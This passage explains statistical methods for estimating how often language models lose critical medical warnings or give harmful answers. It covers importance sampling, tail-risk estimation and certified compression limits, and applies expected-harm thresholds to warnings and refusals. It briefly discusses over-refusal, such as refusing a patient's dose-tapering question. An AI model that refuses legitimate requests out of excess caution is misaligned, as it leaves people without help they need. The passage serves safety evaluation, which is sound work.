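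If the checker detects only a share $s$ of the losses, the bound rises to roughly $3/(ns)$. The fact-by-fact pipeline for clinical notes, for example, detected 24.6% of omissions. At that rate, 300 trials without a detected loss would support a bound of about 4%.

### Estimating rarer failures

Replaying real conversations is the most direct way to estimate rates of unwanted behaviour that aren't too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent chats, removing the old model's reply and generating a new one with the model awaiting release. The predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, with occasional errors roughly ten times larger. The method couldn't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Public conversations gave less accurate estimates than recent private ones, but they still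 let outsiders run a version of the test.

Importance sampling can measure lower failure rates by sampling failures more often than they occur in use, then weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose 1% of questions concern methotrexate, and the pipeline loses the warning in 5% of those and never in others. The overall loss rate is 0.05%, so 1,000 ordinary trials would produce 0.5 losses on average. If methotrexate makes up half of the test instead, 500 questions should produce 25 losses. Each loss gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated rate is 25 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.05%, which matches the true rate.

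In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a program to learn which questions to sample more often. They varied the names and numbers in school maths problems and found that errors clustered. In one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors involved the fraction 2/7. The largest saving was 156-fold, but many were less than fivefold. The method works poorly when failures are scattered, and the initial search must find some failures to learn from. When a model made no errors in a million runs, they could conclude only that its error rate was below about 5.3 in a million. This bound is higher than the 3 in a million from the formula above because they used a stricter confidence level.

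A question may also draw a harmful answer in only a small fraction of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful questions, asked without tricks. When Llama 3.1 8B always took its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

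To avoid drawing so many samples, they altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. They sampled from this altered model $q$ and weighted each answer by how likely it was under the original model $p$:

$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_j)}{q(y_j)}\,h(y_j)$$

where $h(y_j)$ is 1 if a judge calls answer $y_j$ harmful and 0 otherwise. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights. Applying it to lost warnings would need a version of the model that often omits them, as well as a judge that notices the omission.

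Estimates for one question don't carry over well to others. Rewording a question while keeping its meaning often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Llama 3.1 8B, the probability rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A developer therefore needs to test a sample of questions rather than estimate the risk precisely for one. If 0.1% of questions have a high risk of getting an answer that omits a warning, the chance that a set of 1,000 questions includes at least one of them is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses extreme value statistics to project how such risks grow with the number of queries. The forecast depends on future questions resembling those in the test.

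*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating the probability of a rare failure without access to the model's weights. The method keeps the prompts that gave the most severe responses, varies them to find more responses at least as severe, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth and 20% of the last set meets the definition of failure, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.2$, or 1 in 5,000. In tests on overlong and repetitive answers, as few as 200 model calls were enough.

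However, those prompts are strings of tokens derived from random numbers, so the rates don't estimate how often real users would see the failure. The method also needs degrees of severity to guide its search, but an answer either includes "never daily" or doesn't. The number of missing facts might work as a substitute.

All of these sampling methods need to find some failures before they can give a useful estimate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also tried extrapolating from a model's internal activations, which can give an estimate without any examples of failure. This did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. They tested only small models, single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were independent of one another, so the method is still far from being able to predict when a chatbot will omit a warning.

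### Choosing by expected harm

Once a developer has estimated how often a patient needs a warning, likelihood doesn't have to decide whether to include it. Let $p$ be the chance that the patient needs the warning, $C_o$ the cost of omitting it when they do, and $C_u$ the cost of including it when they don't. Omitting the warning has an expected cost of $pC_o$, and including it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_u$. Including it is better when

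$$p > \frac{C_u}{C_u + C_o}$$

If omitting a needed warning is 100 times as harmful as including an unneeded one, including the warning minimizes expected harm when the probability that it is needed exceeds 1/101, just under 1%. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms.

| Cost of omitting a needed warning | Cost of an unneeded warning | Include it when the chance of need exceeds |
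|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.10% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 33% |

The harm from each error is hard to estimate, but the decision often doesn't depend on an exact figure. If the harm weight for an omission could be anywhere from 50 to 500, the threshold lies between 2.0% and 0.2%. A warning that 10% of patients need is above the threshold throughout that range.

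Prescription records or clinicians' judgements would give a better estimate of the chance that the warning is needed than the probability of its words, which can be tiny for any one wording.

Likelihood can still help estimate the chance of an error. *Towards Trustworthy Lexical Simplification* (Hayakawa, Bott and Saggion, 2025) used small models to replace difficult words with easier ones for readers who may have disabilities. Low-probability replacements were more often harmful, for example because they changed the meaning. In Spanish, rejecting improbable replacements from one model cut harmful replacements from 19% to 10% of cases and beneficial ones only from 63% to 61%. In German, the same approach cut harmful replacements from 51% to 10%, but it also cut beneficial ones from 38% to 16%.

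Those filters are worthwhile only if the harm they prevent outweighs the benefit they lose. The Spanish filter prevents nine harmful replacements for every two good ones it loses, so it is worthwhile if a harmful replacement does more than about a fifth as much harm as a good one does good. The German filter prevents 41 and loses 22, which raises that threshold to about half. These figures come from 100 examples per language with one annotator each, and the researchers seem to have set each cutoff on the same examples they used to report the result. Filtering also missed some errors, such as grammatical mistakes in Japanese that had fairly high probabilities.

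### The cost of too many warnings

The threshold of 1/101 assumes that a warning always prevents the harm. If readers act on a warning only a fraction $e$ of the time, the threshold becomes $C_u/(C_u + eC_o)$. With the same $C_u$ and $C_o$ and $e = 0.2$, a warning is worth including only if the chance that it is needed exceeds about 4.8%.

Extra warnings may also make readers less likely to act on the important one. Suppose a patient certainly needs one critical warning, and ten others each have a 2% chance of applying. Readers act on a warning 80% of the time when it appears alone and 50% of the time when all eleven appear. Omitting or ignoring a warning that applies causes 100 units of harm, and showing one that doesn't apply causes 1.

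| Warnings shown | Harm from the critical risk | Harm from the other ten risks | Cost of unneeded warnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical one only | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| All eleven | 50 | 10 | 9.8 | 69.8 |

Each of the ten extra warnings passes the test on its own, because the 2% chance that it is needed exceeds the 1.2% threshold. But together they raise the expected harm by almost 30, so the developer should compare whole answers and not just single warnings. The 80% and 50% figures are invented, and a real decision would require measuring how many readers follow the critical instruction as the number of other warnings grows.

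The same calculation applies to refusals. If answering a harmful request has a harm weight of 100 and refusing a harmless one has a weight of 5, refusing is better when the chance that the request is harmful exceeds 4.8%. If refusing could leave someone without urgent advice and has a weight of 50, the threshold rises to 33%. Refusing a patient who is about to run out of alprazolam and asks how to reduce the dose is closer to the second case. Refusing too often may also lead people to ask a less careful source.

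### Weights, hard rules and certified limits

A developer can make a score account for harm by weighting errors. In the earlier example with summed log-probabilities, the answer without a warning scored −100 and the one with an unusual warning scored −120. A penalty of 10 for omitting the warning would lower the first score to −110, which is still higher than −120. The penalty has to exceed 20 here, and a longer or less predictable warning would require a larger one. Weights can handle trade-offs between many small risks, but a large enough gain elsewhere in the score can always outweigh the penalty for a missing warning.

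A hard rule removes that possibility. For example, the system can reject any answer about methotrexate for arthritis that omits the weekly schedule, or the compressor can be set never to delete certain spans. Hard rules suit the few facts that must never be lost, but they need a reliable way to recognise each fact and the situations where it applies.

A certified limit accepts that some failures will occur and bounds how often. Kang and colleagues apply this to the KV cache. They count a failure when compression lowers a request's score by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the same request without compression. The procedure is as follows:

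1. Before looking at any results, choose the size of drop that counts as a failure, the highest acceptable failure rate (5%), the confidence level (95%) and an order of settings from mild to severe compression.
2. Run a calibration set with the mildest setting and without compression, and count the failures.
3. Certify the setting if so few failures would occur at most 5% of the time when the true rate is 5% or higher.
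4. Move to the next setting, and stop at the first one that doesn't pass. Use the last certified setting, or no compression if none passed.

With 1,200 requests, a setting passes if it has at most 47 failures, or 3.9%. Simply comparing the observed rate with 5% would allow 60. One method had 48 failures when it kept 30% of the cache, so the procedure chose the previous setting, which kept 35%. On new requests, the 30% setting failed 5.3% of the time and the 35% setting failed 4.0%. The fixed order of testing also matters, because trying many settings and picking whichever passed would make a false pass more likely.

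The guarantee covers the average over the tasks in the calibration set. On a separate benchmark, a certified setting failed on 3.5% of new requests overall but on 29 of 100 requests in a task to find the most common words. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes in the kinds of requests users send. And because it compares compressed with uncompressed results, it can't detect when the model would have omitted a warning without compression too.

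To certify that warnings survive, a developer could count each lost critical fact as a failure. With a failure limit of 1% and 300 cases, the test would allow no failures, the same result as the sample-size formula. Each severity grade, and each drug that matters, would need its own calibration set.

All three approaches depend on the list of critical content, but an incomplete list affects them in different ways.

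| Approach | What it needs | What happens to a warning missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Costs on one scale and the chance that each warning applies | Losing it adds no penalty, so a small gain in likelihood can outweigh it |
| Hard rules | A reliable way to detect each listed fact | It has no protection, and protected text may push it out |
| Certified limits | A calibration set that resembles future use, and a checker that detects losses | Losing it doesn't count as a failure, so the certificate can hold while the warning disappears |

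When space is limited, a hard rule that protects listed words can cause an unlisted warning to be cut. Suppose a compressor keeps the 300 best-scoring tokens, and a new rule reserves 60 of those places for listed words that it would otherwise have cut. Only the top 240 of the other tokens now fit, so a word from an unlisted warning that ranked 250th is cut, though it would have been kept without the rule.

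Two independent lists give a rough estimate of how many critical facts both miss. If one pharmacist lists 20 facts, another lists 18, and 15 appear on both, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 15 = 24. The combined list has 23, so about one fact may be missing. This assumes that each pharmacist's chance of listing a fact doesn't depend on whether the other listed it. If both work from the same guidance, they will probably overlook the same facts and the estimate will be too low. Having one of them start from reports of patient harm would make the lists more independent, and any fact found only in those reports should go into the next audit.
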